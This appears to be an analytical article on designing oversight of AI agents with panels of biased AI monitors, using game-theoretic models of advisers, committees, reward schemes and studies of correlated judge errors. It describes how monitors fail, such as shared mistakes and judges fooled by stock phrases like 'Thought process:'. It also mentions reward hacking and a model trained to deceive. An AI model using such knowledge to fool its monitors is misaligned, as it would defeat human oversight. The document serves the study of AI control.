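| | Guilty, convicted | Guilty, acquitted | Innocent, convicted | Innocent, acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosecutor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defense lawyer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

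In every column, the judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the judge's goals are an exact mix of theirs.

Suppose each lawyer chooses a reporting policy as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who hears nothing convicts everyone. The defense lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Half of the people it vouches for are then guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in the example an indifferent judge acquits. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 for a judge who knows the truth, and is no better than the payoff from convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

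The lawyers won't keep these policies once they take each other into account. The prosecutor's payoff is 2/3. If the prosecutor revealed the truth in every case instead, the judge would convict all the guilty, and the prosecutor's payoff would rise to 4/3. More generally, if full disclosure would raise the judge's payoff, it must also raise at least one lawyer's payoff, because the judge's payoff is the sum of the two. That lawyer has a reason to disclose, so the judge's payoff is at least 2 in any equilibrium.

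The benefit comes from rivalry, not variety alone. If developers each tune a monitor in isolation, the overseer could end up with opposed monitors and learn nothing.

### What commitment adds

The prosecutor gains from disclosure only if the judge believes it. The judge can believe it in this model because each adviser commits to a reporting policy before the case arrives, and the judge sees that policy. Collina and colleagues compare this to a company fixing a model's weights and deploying it. Under cheap talk, where advisers make no such commitment, a prosecutor the judge trusted would call every defendant guilty, so announcing a new policy of honesty would change nothing.

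Commitment alone can be enough for full disclosure. In the masking problem, a single monitor that could commit to a reporting policy would report θ exactly, so the engineer wouldn't need a second one. In the trial, a lone lawyer with a credible policy still does best by hiding some of the facts, so full disclosure requires a rival as well as commitment.

It is debatable how far deployed monitors are committed to a particular way of reporting. Their weights stay fixed between updates, but a new prompt or further training can change how they report. Collina and colleagues expect cheap-talk models to become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory between sessions.

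### Three guarantees

The paper has three main theorems, which differ in how the overseer uses the models and in what else has to be true.

| What the overseer does | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the models and makes the best decision | An aligned model could lead the overseer to exactly the right decision | Within 2ε of the payoff with an aligned model |
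| Tells all the models its honest estimates, then usually picks the option that looks best | The overseer's information and the models' partly substitute for each other | Within 2ε of the payoff with full information, minus some error terms |
| Tests each model, then uses only the best one | None | Within 2ε of the payoff with an aligned model |

The first theorem needs its assumption so that it does not matter which model becomes honest. An overseer who learns exactly the right decision will take it, whichever model the information came from. If an aligned model could only bring the overseer close to the right decision, the overseer's choice might depend on which model provided the information, and the argument about who gains from disclosure would fail.

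In the second theorem, the overseer avoids this problem by choosing a little randomly. It picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is the option's estimated value and a high λ means it nearly always picks the best. Small differences in what it has learned then cause only small differences in what it does. The overseer can lose up to (log of the number of options)/λ by choosing this way, plus any remaining error in the estimates. The proof bounds that error using the number of rounds of conversation, but the bound is very loose. With two options and a 10% chance of failure, it takes about 60 trillion rounds to bring the main error term down to 0.1. The theorem shows that an approximate version of the result exists, but it can't be used to decide how long to question a monitor.

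In the third theorem, the overseer evaluates several models and contracts with one, as companies already do when choosing between products. The overseer's decisions still affect the utility of the models that lose. Any of them could win the contract by offering the policy an aligned model would have chosen, and at least one would gain by doing so if the current winner is much worse than that policy. This guarantee requires the least of the overseer, but the evaluation has to measure how good the overseer's decisions will be, and a model must not behave differently once chosen.

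### Ethics, films and polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted mix of real models' judgments can approximate a user's. For ethics, the user was GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person. They rephrased that prompt 100 ways to create a panel of 100 imperfect copies. For films, the target was the average rating from human viewers, and the panel again came from 100 differently worded prompts. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

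With all 100 panel members, the best mix with non-negative weights had about 52% less squared error than the best single member for ethics and about 75% less for films. The best mixes used only about 18 members for ethics and 26 for films. A plain average did poorly, and for films was worse than the best single member. The results were similar when the panel consisted of distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

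The third test measured how well a panel of nine language models could match individual Americans' answers to opinion polls. Across the four survey topics shown, the best weighted mix of the models matched those answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as models were added.

This is encouraging but falls short of the theorems' condition, which limits the largest gap over the relevant decisions and states. The experiments report average squared error instead. The "person" in the ethics test was itself a prompt, and in the first version of the test the panel members were rewordings of that prompt, so some mix of them was likely to match it closely.

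The researchers also computed equilibria of the third theorem's game, using tables of preferences for up to six models. The user's payoff in the worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical bound and was often well above it. Going from one model to two significantly improved the payoff in most cases. No language model chose a strategy in these simulations, so how trained monitors would compete remains untested.

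A good mix could arise if developers all try to match the user's goals and their errors are random and independent, because many such errors mostly cancel out when averaged. By the paper's formula, with ten possible decisions and ten possible states, about 415 such models would bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. But developers train on much of the same data with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

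No mix of goals can correct a mistake that all the models make, either. In this theory, the models all see the same evidence, and competition makes them share it. If they all misread a log in the same way, the overseer does only as well as with one aligned model that misreads it too.

### Nine judges and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets on everyday inference. In two datasets, the judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picked the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct.

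The overlap determines how many independent votes the panel is worth. If k judges make equally large errors with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This equals the variance for n independent judges, where

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes, and five were equivalent to 1.96. Adding judges can't raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges' mistakes are less correlated with the others'.

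For the engineer, suppose each monitor's reading of the logs has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single monitor's errors then add 0.01 to the loss. Averaging nine monitors would cut this to 0.0011 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.0046 with a correlation of 0.391. Adding more monitors with the same error and correlation could not bring it below 0.0039.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if each judge had kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently of the other judges. The table includes a fourth test, in which the judges picked the better of two AI answers.

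| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, main dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks and tied it on the fourth. (An overseer can find out which judge is best only by testing them on questions with known answers.) On the main dataset, dropping any one of six judges would have made the majority vote more accurate.

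When all nine judges gave the same answer on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, and an engineer who sees nine monitors clear the same request should count them as two independent monitors.

Hard questions explain little of this. The simulation accounted for all judges doing worse on them, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on the main dataset. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges in the same family and 0.39 between judges in different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A judge's leniency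 toward its own family is thus a separate problem from the mistakes it shares with judges in general.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, and the majority isn't always right, so some of the "shared mistakes" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The judges are also no longer the strongest models, and the tasks were short classification problems. Monitors that read long records of an agent's actions, with different tools and instructions, could share fewer mistakes. An overseer can check by computing how many votes a panel is worth on old cases.

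### Correcting for what judges share

Kohli tested whether other ways of combining the votes could correct for the judges' shared mistakes. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or using a standard algorithm that infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed about 21% on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

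*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as the result of both the answer's true quality and other features that sway many judges at once, such as length or an impressive style. The method uses correlations between judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from patterns that run through the whole panel, then estimates quality from one of those patterns. It doesn't need any known correct answers.

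The researchers tested the method on 12 public datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small models. One version of the method had the lowest error on all six datasets where judges gave numerical scores. The largest improvement over taking the most common score was 26.8%, on a dataset of chatbot answers, where the improvement over a plain average was about 9%. For yes-or-no questions and comparisons, the better of the method's two versions was the most accurate approach on five of the six datasets.

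The method can also show what influences the judges. On a set of conference peer reviews, one pattern it classed as irrelevant to quality had a 0.49 correlation with review length. The method also gave some protection against a known trick, in which a wrong answer contains only a stock phrase that judges take as a sign of careful work. When the phrase was "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted the wrong answer 67% of the time, while the corrected panel never accepted it. When the phrase was "Solution", the correction reduced acceptance only from 56% to 37%.

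The method's weak point is identifying which pattern in the scores reflects quality. By default, it treats whatever moves the judges' scores together most strongly as quality. If confident language raises every monitor's scores, and affects them more than the danger of the action does, the method will label confidence as quality and correct the scores in the wrong direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of cases that people have rated. These cases would also help an overseer choose between the two versions of the method. On one dataset, one version was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, which was worse than a simple majority vote.

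Kohli argues that methods of this kind have the same limit as the others, but didn't test them. The two sets of results are compatible. The small judges in *CARE* were swayed by features that leave a trace in the scores that a statistical method can find. When nine strong models all miss the same point because none of them understood the question, their scores contain no such trace.

### Choosing between conflicting answers

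When panel members disagree, the overseer at least has some information to use, though students in the Hong Kong experiment sometimes ignored both reports when two conflicted. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared ways of resolving disagreement within teams of question-answering models. In their data, how a team combined its answers mattered more than which models were on it.

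The study used 42 tasks and measured how often each team's final answer beat a single strong model's, so a score of 0.5 means the team and the model did equally well.

| Team | How the final answer was produced | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | A judge picked one answer | 0.810 |
| Different models | Majority vote | 0.496 |
| Different models | A model blended all the answers into one | 0.179 |
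| Copies of one model | A judge picked one answer | 0.512 |

A simple model explains the pattern. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer, and B the quality that copies of the best single model would achieve. Rate the selector from 0, for picking at random, to 1, for always finding the best answer. A diverse team is worth having if the selector's rating is above

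(B − M)/(O − M).

If B is 0.8, M is 0.7 and O is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5. Below that, the weaker members lower the result more often than they supply the winning answer. Blending does badly because it averages the one good answer with worse ones, which loses the benefit of having varied members.

The sizes of these effects are doubtful because some of the judges who scored the results had also picked the answers. When independent judges scored the results, the effects were in the same direction but 53% to 67% smaller.

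These teams wrote answers rather than monitoring anything, so their results apply only partly to oversight. Averaging two numbers with opposite biases is sensible, but blending nine written assessments into one summary is closer to the method that failed. If one of nine monitors has found the stolen password in the logs, the engineer needs to see that report by itself. But picking the right report requires some ability to check it, and an overseer who can check reports well has less need of a panel.

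### Scoring monitors against their peers

Rewarding a monitor for accuracy requires cases with known answers. Without them, a developer can reward each monitor based on how well its report fits with another monitor's. Bergemann and colleagues work through a two-state example that we can adapt to monitors.

In one example, two monitors review an agent's requests, and both would rather approve everything. Half of the requests are safe, and neither monitor sees a warning sign on these. On each dangerous request, exactly one monitor sees a sign, and the two are equally likely to be the one that does. A monitor that sees a sign can therefore be sure that the other sees none, while a monitor that sees no sign puts the probability that the other also sees none at 2/3.

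The developer scores each monitor's report as a forecast of the other monitor's report. The score is twice the probability the forecast assigned to the other monitor's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities.

| This monitor's report | Score if the other reports "clear" | Score if the other reports "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Warning" | 1 | −1 |

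If the other monitor is honest, a monitor that sees a warning sign scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. A monitor that sees nothing scores 5/9 on average for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a warning. Honesty therefore scores 2/9 more in both cases. The reward also cancels the monitor's preference for approval. The developer can multiply the scores until they outweigh any other motive, because increasing an AI system's rewards costs nothing.

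The developer doesn't have to know which bias a given monitor has, but it needs a complete list of the possible kinds of monitor, including each kind's preferences and its beliefs about the others. Two kinds with different preferences but the same beliefs would earn the same scores, so the method couldn't separate them. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark for what is possible.

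They also describe a more practical version by Qiu and colleagues (2026), in which an expert model estimates how likely one participant's answer is given another's, so the developer doesn't need to know the participants' beliefs. A model that had been trained to deceive regained most of its lost accuracy when it was trained on examples chosen using these scores. The scoring worked better when the participants were larger relative to the expert, which is promising for overseeing systems stronger than the overseer's own.

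Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the scores in the table, but there are others. If one monitor always reports a warning and the other always reports "clear", they score 1 and 1/9, and neither can do better by changing alone. The engineer then blocks everything and learns nothing. Peer scoring also doesn't catch shared mistakes, because it rewards monitors for reporting what they believe. If both overlook the same attack, their honest reports of "clear" support each other.

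### Linking two monitors' rewards

Bergemann and colleagues' other scheme is for agents that act instead of reporting. Suppose the engineer lets the privacy monitor mask one half of the logs and the security monitor mask the other half. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, each half would be off by 0.1. The engineer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how big they are.

In this case, the scheme amounts to a penalty for disagreement. If a₁ and a₂ are the two masking levels, each monitor loses an extra

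(1/(2η) − 1/2) × (a₁ − a₂)²,

where η is a small number the engineer chooses. With η = 0.1 the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference. In the unique equilibrium, the privacy monitor masks θ + 0.01 and the security monitor θ − 0.01. The engineer's combined loss on the two halves falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and a smaller η would bring it as close to zero as the engineer likes.

The penalty works here because the monitors' biases cancel. A reward for agreement only pulls two agents toward each other, and they could agree on something wrong. If the biases were 0.1 and −0.05, the same penalty would bring both monitors to within 0.01 of θ + 0.025, the average of their two targets. If both were biased toward 0.1 more masking, they would already agree, and the penalty would change nothing.

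A developer who knew that the second bias is always half the first, in the opposite direction, could fix this by making the privacy monitor's penalty a little more than twice as large. In general, the developer must know a rule for calculating one bias from the other, and the two must always have opposite signs. The gap between the two actions then reveals both biases, so the rewards can correct for them. Both monitors must also know the rule and observe θ without error. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to link rewards when no such rule exists, which is probably usual for monitors from different developers.

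### The aligned adviser or the better informed one

An overseer assembling a panel may have to choose between a monitor that shares its priorities and one that knows more. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who faces a similar choice. One adviser has views close to the leader's, but its information is less precise or overlaps with what the leader already knows. The other is more biased but has better or more independent information.

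In the model, the leader and each adviser get one clue about the state θ. Each clue is "yes" with probability θ and "no" otherwise. If the leader has k clues of equal quality and m of them are "yes", the best estimate of θ is (m + 1)/(k + 2). An adviser who lies about one clue moves the decision by 1/(k + 2). An adviser with bias b gains from lying only if this move is less than 2b, because a larger move leaves the decision farther from the adviser's target than honesty would. So an adviser is honest as long as b is at most 1/(2(k + 2)).

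| Who informs the leader | Largest bias at which an adviser is honest | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Own clue only | – | 0.056 |
| Own clue and one adviser | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Own clue and two advisers | 0.1 | 0.033 |

Adding an honest adviser weakens the other advisers' incentive to be honest. The leader has more information and so reacts less to any one report, which makes a lie less likely to push the decision further than the liar wants.

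This leads to some odd hiring decisions. Suppose the aligned adviser has a bias of 0.05 and information almost as good as the other's. If the better informed adviser has a bias of 0.09, the leader should consult both. At 0.11, the better informed adviser will be honest only if it is the sole adviser, so the leader should drop the aligned one, whose information is worth slightly less. At 0.13, the better informed adviser won't be honest in any arrangement, so the leader should consult the aligned one instead. Park and Squintani advise a new leader whose views differ from those of the previous government to keep the experienced advisers and not mix them with inexperienced loyalists. They cite Barack Obama's decision to retain Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defense secretary.

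The order of priority is different for delegation. The leader should delegate the decision only to the more aligned adviser, and only if that adviser's views lie between the leader's and the other adviser's, because the more biased adviser will then be honest with it. But if nobody knows whether the better informed adviser is biased, it is sometimes better to put that adviser in charge, even though its expected bias is larger.

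The point about honesty applies only to AI monitors that adjust their reports according to how the overseer will use them. A monitor that adds a constant bias, as most of the language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues did, should be as informative on a panel of nine as alone. If the overseer knows the bias, there is little reason to prefer the aligned monitor. The best monitor to add is the one that shares the fewest mistakes with those already on the panel, provided it is accurate enough to be useful.

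## A biased monitor between people and a stronger AI

A monitor sometimes has to rely on the system it is checking. The agent that would copy the logs may have read all ten million lines, while the privacy monitor has read only a few. The agent may also be biased. Suppose its training punished leaks so harshly that it favors even more masking than the privacy monitor does. The engineer then has to deal with two biases, b for the agent and w for the monitor.

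The monitor could question the agent and pass on what it learns, as a legislative committee does with a lobbyist. It could also restrain the agent, for which it needs to know something about the agent's bias but not much about the logs.

### A committee that questions a lobbyist

Much of what Congress knows about a subject comes from interest groups, which often write the first drafts of bills. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, model this with a lobbyist who knows θ, a committee that doesn't, and a floor that has the final say. The lobbyist sends the committee a private message, and the committee sends the floor a bill. Before any of this, the floor chooses the rule and the committee's bias. (The 2012 study of House votes tested a similar model, with a bill's sponsor as the informed party.)

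When the lobbyist's bias is between 0 and 1/2, there is always a biased committee that does better than one that shares the floor's preferences.

Under the closed rule, Ambrus and colleagues assume the status quo is bad enough that the floor accepts any bill, so the committee effectively decides. The floor then loses w² from the committee's bias, plus the loss from vague advice given by a lobbyist whose bias differs from the committee's by b − w. A committee with a bias closer to the lobbyist's gets better advice but makes decisions further from what the floor wants.

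| Lobbyist's bias b | Floor's loss if it asks the lobbyist directly | Open rule, best committee | Closed rule, best committee | Bias of that closed-rule committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.150 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0 |

When the lobbyist's bias is at most 1/6, the floor does best with a committee that has the same bias, which amounts to letting the lobbyist write the law. When the lobbyist's bias is between 1/6 and about 0.32, the best committee's bias lies between the floor's and the lobbyist's. For instance, if a banking bill requires inside knowledge from investment banks, the floor would want a committee partly aligned with Wall Street.

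Above 0.32, the floor should instead keep the decision and appoint a committee biased against the lobbyist, with w = −(1 − 2b)/3. Ambrus and colleagues give the example of budget committees, which people commonly think are more frugal than the chamber, while the groups that lobby them want more money.

### Why an opposed committee helps

In the worked example, a lobbyist has a bias of 0.3, which is above 1/4, so the lobbyist can't inform the floor directly. The lobbyist would say "high" even for states just below the boundary between "low" and "high", wherever that boundary lay.

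A committee with a bias of −2/15 (about −0.133) makes possible an equilibrium in which the lobbyist says "low" when θ is below 2/15 and "high" otherwise. The committee relays every "low". After a "high", it proposes the high figure about 87% of the time and the low one about 13%. The floor can't tell which low proposals began as a "high", so it chooses 0.3 after any low proposal. After a high proposal, it chooses 0.567.

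The lobbyist has less reason to exaggerate because a low proposal no longer leads to such a low decision. At θ = 0, the floor's choice of 0.3 is exactly what the lobbyist wants. At θ = 2/15, the lobbyist wants 0.433, which is halfway between the floor's two choices, so it switches messages at that point. After a "high" message, the committee expects θ to be 0.567 and wants a decision 0.133 lower, which is also 0.433. Because this is halfway between the floor's two choices, the committee is indifferent between the two proposals and willing to randomize between them.

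The floor's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070. At this bias, the closed rule with a committee at 0.15 is still slightly better, at 0.066. Ambrus and colleagues point out that the committee doesn't actually have to pick its proposals at random. If the floor is slightly unsure of the committee's bias, the choices of a committee with a definite preference look random to the floor.

An engineer could get the same effect without a biased monitor by using a program that changes 13% of the agent's "high" reports to "low", provided the engineer sees only the altered reports. This works because the best result with a biased committee equals the best result with a neutral mediator that adds noise. But the gain is small, and it depends on the agent being strategic. If the agent reports the state plus its bias, as most language models did in the tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the noise only removes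 information.

Li's earlier model in *The messenger game* (2007) gives another reason why an extreme committee may do little harm. Interest groups withhold their most precise information from a committee they expect to misrepresent it. The committee may then know too little to tell when lying would benefit it, and so pass the message on honestly. In that model, a committee never improves on direct communication. Ambrus and colleagues attribute this result to the fact that the model covers only the open rule and leaves out random behavior.

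### When the engineer can't choose the monitor

A company will probably use the same few monitors for many agents, just as Congress uses the same committees for many bills. If the monitor's bias is fixed, the engineer can still choose the rule. Ambrus and colleagues prove that the open rule is always better if the committee and the lobbyist lean in opposite directions. The lobbyist would tell such a committee even less than it would tell the floor, and the committee would shift the decision toward its own preference.

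The closed rule is also a mistake when the committee's bias is above about 0.29, the limit for full delegation. It works best when the lobbyist's bias is moderate and the committee leans the same way without being much more biased. A privacy monitor that leans toward more masking may serve the engineer well as the decision-maker if the agent also leans toward more masking, but badly if the agent leans toward less.

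The choice of rule also depends on who sets the fallback. Ambrus and colleagues cite a result by Mylovanov which implies that the closed rule is never worse than the open rule if the floor can choose the status quo in advance. For example, suppose a monitor with a bias of 0.1 knows θ, and the engineer sets the fallback at 0.9. When θ is below 0.8, the engineer accepts masking of θ + 0.1, because 0.9 would be further off. When θ is above 0.8, the engineer rejects the proposal and gets 0.9. Delegating with a cap of 0.9 would produce the same outcome. Ambrus and colleagues consider choosing the status quo in advance unrealistic for a legislature, which would have to pass one law just to prepare for the next, but an engineer can usually change a default setting.

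### Three powers over a stronger system

In the last example of their paper, Bergemann and colleagues study a monitor that restrains a stronger system, the agent. The agent knows θ and chooses the masking. The monitor doesn't know θ but sees the agent's bias b, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The engineer knows w but not b, and decides in advance which of three powers to give the monitor.

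With the power to *approve or reject*, the monitor either lets the agent act freely, so that the masking is θ + b, or imposes 0.5. The engineer's loss is b² after an approval and 1/12 after a rejection. The monitor approves whenever

(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w².

With w = 0.1, the monitor approves agents with biases from about −0.21 to 0.41, while the engineer would approve those from −0.29 to 0.29. The monitor is too lenient toward agents that share its leaning and too strict toward those that lean the other way.

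When the monitor can *limit the permitted actions*, it caps masking for agents that want more of it than the monitor does and sets a minimum for agents that want less. The cap is 1 + 2w − b, which is 0.9 for an agent with a bias of 0.3, whereas the engineer would have set it at 0.7. For an unbiased agent, the monitor requires masking of at least 2w − b, which is 0.2, although the engineer would rather not restrict such an agent. If the agent's bias differs from the monitor's by 1/2 or more, the monitor allows only one action, w + 1/2.

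A monitor that can *set the rewards* adds −2(b − w)a to the agent's payoff. An agent with a bias of 0.3 then loses 0.4 per unit of masking, and an unbiased agent gains 0.2 per unit. In both cases the agent's best choice is θ + w, which is also the monitor's preferred choice. Bergemann and colleagues compare this to training in which a weaker AI helps score a stronger one. They cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) in which a second model criticized the first before a judge assigned the reward, and the first model learned to exploit its grader less.

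The table gives the losses for w = 0.1 and two kinds of agent.

| | Approve or reject | Limit actions | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's loss, unbiased agent | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0100 |
| Engineer's loss, agent with b = 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0633 | 0.0100 |
| Monitor's loss, unbiased agent | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0 |
| Monitor's loss, agent with b = 0.3 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0 |

The monitor's loss falls from left to right in both rows because each power includes the one before it. Approving and rejecting each amount to permitting a particular set of actions, and the monitor can enforce any such set with a reward schedule that makes all other actions infinitely unattractive. A monitor with more power can always do what it would have done with less, so it never ends up worse off.

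The engineer has no such guarantee, because the monitor uses its extra options to pursue its own goals. It makes an unbiased agent mask too much, when that agent would otherwise have chosen exactly the right masking. But it also restrains the biased agent. Giving the monitor control of the rewards replaces an unknown bias b with a known bias w, which is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to be more biased than the monitor.

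### Which power is best for the engineer

Let p be the probability that the agent has a bias of 0.3 rather than zero. The engineer's expected loss is 0.09p if the monitor can approve or reject, about 0.0027 + 0.0607p if it can limit actions, and 0.01 if it can set rewards. The first two losses are equal at p = 1/11, or about 0.09, and the last two at p = 11/91, or about 0.12.

| Probability p of a biased agent | Approve or reject | Limit actions | Set rewards |
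|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

So the engineer should give the monitor more power as biased agents become more common, and less as the monitor's own bias increases. With p fixed at 0.05, the monitor should set rewards when w is below about 0.058, limit actions when w is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and approve or reject when w is higher.

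Limiting actions is best only for a narrow range of p, and by no more than 0.0006, so an engineer with a rough idea of p loses little by ignoring this option. Letting the monitor approve or reject agents makes no difference in this example, because it approves both kinds. Rejection matters only for agents with much larger biases. An agent with a bias of 0.5 would cause a loss of 0.25 if it acted freely, and the monitor and the engineer would both prefer to stop it.

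The engineer could also set a single cap for every agent, without a monitor. When one agent in ten is biased, the best cap is about 0.905 and the loss is 0.0066, lower than with any of the three powers. Most of the gain comes from ruling out masking above 1. In this example, the monitor is worth using only when p is above about 0.15, and then it should set the rewards. When biased agents are rare, the monitor's knowledge of an agent's bias helps the engineer little, while its own bias affects every decision.

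### A reward menu that makes honesty pay

The engineer knows w but can't correct for it by adding a penalty of 2w per unit of masking to whatever reward the monitor picks, because the monitor would pick a different reward that cancelled the penalty. The engineer has to restrict the monitor's choice instead, and Bergemann and colleagues show how to do this in a way that reduces the engineer's loss to zero.

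The engineer writes a list of reward schedules in advance, one for each bias the agent might have. The monitor chooses a schedule by reporting a figure for the agent's bias, b̂. The schedule subtracts 2b̂ from the agent's reward for each unit of masking, so the agent behaves as if its bias were b − b̂. If the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor reports 0.3, the two cancel and the masking equals θ.

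With only this charge, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.2. The agent would then act as if its bias were 0.1, and the monitor would get its preferred outcome, θ + 0.1.

To deter this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions far outside the normal range of 0 to 1, such as 1.8 and −0.8. The agent may take no other action outside that range. If it takes either extreme action, the usual charge still applies, but it also earns a bonus of 0.64. This is the square of 0.8, the distance from each extreme action to the nearest end of the range.

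After an honest report, the agent has no reason to choose an extreme action. It wants to mask θ, which lies between 0 and 1, so either extreme is at least 0.8 from its target. The resulting loss is at least 0.64, and the bonus never exceeds it. After a report that is too low, the agent's target is sometimes above 1. No action in the normal range then matches the target exactly, and the action at 1.8 with its bonus becomes the better choice. Similarly, a report that is too high sometimes puts the target below 0, and the agent then chooses −0.8.

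Suppose the monitor reports 0.2 for an agent with a bias of 0.3. For 90% of logs, the agent's choice exactly matches the monitor's ideal. For logs with θ above 0.9, the agent chooses 1.8, which is far above even the monitor's ideal. The monitor's average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.010 for an honest report.

Smaller lies don't help the monitor either. If it reports 0.29, the agent chooses 1.8 for only 1% of logs. The monitor loses about 0.005 from that 1% and gains about 0.002 from the slight extra masking of the other 99%. The gain and the loss shrink together as the lie shrinks, so no lie is small enough to benefit the monitor.

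The engineer doesn't need to know w for this, only a limit w̄ on its size. The upper extreme action has to be above

1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄),

and the lower one is its mirror image. For a limit of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.56. An extreme action at 1.8 deters any monitor with a bias of up to about 0.18.

### What the menu requires

The limit on w has to be correct. Suppose the engineer uses 1.8 but the monitor's bias is really 0.3. If every bias is on the list, the monitor does best by reporting about 0.11 less than the agent's true bias. The agent then chooses 1.8 for about 11% of logs, and the engineer's loss is 0.092, slightly worse than deciding blind. More distant extreme actions would deter this monitor too, but would do more damage if anything else went wrong.

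The engineer also needs complete control over the rewards. Like peer scoring and linked rewards, the menu assumes that the engineer can give unlimited rewards and loses nothing by giving them. The engineer must also know exactly how strongly the agent responds to rewards, which is harder. If an agent with a bias of 0.3 cares 20% more about rewards than the engineer assumed, it takes an extreme action for about 15% of logs even after an honest report, which gives a loss of 0.117. A smaller bonus would leave some margin for this error, but the monitor could then tell small lies safely. Because AI systems learn about rewards in training, the agent might also have to try the extreme actions to find out how they are rewarded.

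The engineer also has to be willing to let the extreme actions happen. Nobody can mask 1.8 times all the data, so the engineer would have to find real actions that are just as bad, such as deleting the logs at one extreme and publishing them at the other. The agent would need permission to take these actions and a bonus for doing so, though it would almost never take them if everything worked as planned. The engineer can't secretly plan to block them, because a monitor that expected this would have no reason to be honest. A menu like this might suit decisions where the extremes are wasteful but reversible, but it would be reckless for anything that could leak customers' addresses.

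Finally, the menu relies on the monitor seeing the agent's bias exactly. If the monitor misreads the bias by 0.05 in either direction and reports what it saw, the engineer's loss under the menu is 0.036. With the same misreading, a monitor that has a bias of 0.1 and is free to set any reward would cause a loss of only 0.0125. The menu is worse once the monitor's error exceeds about 0.015.

Larger errors in the monitor's estimate of the agent's bias do much more harm. In this example, the agent's true bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the monitor acts on its estimate.

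| Bias the monitor sees | Approve or reject | Limit actions | Set any reward | Reward menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.336 |

The menu is the best arrangement when the monitor reads the agent's bias correctly and the worst when the agent looks unbiased. A monitor that can set any reward also makes the outcome worse when it is fooled, because it rewards the agent for masking more. Approval is the least sensitive to misreading here, but only because the monitor approves this agent regardless of what it observes.

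### How well a monitor can see an agent's bias

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the monitor could learn the agent's bias from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that a model prompted to look for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) was much better at finding it when it could read a coding agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. But the reasoning may leave out part of what led to an action, and training can make it leave out more.

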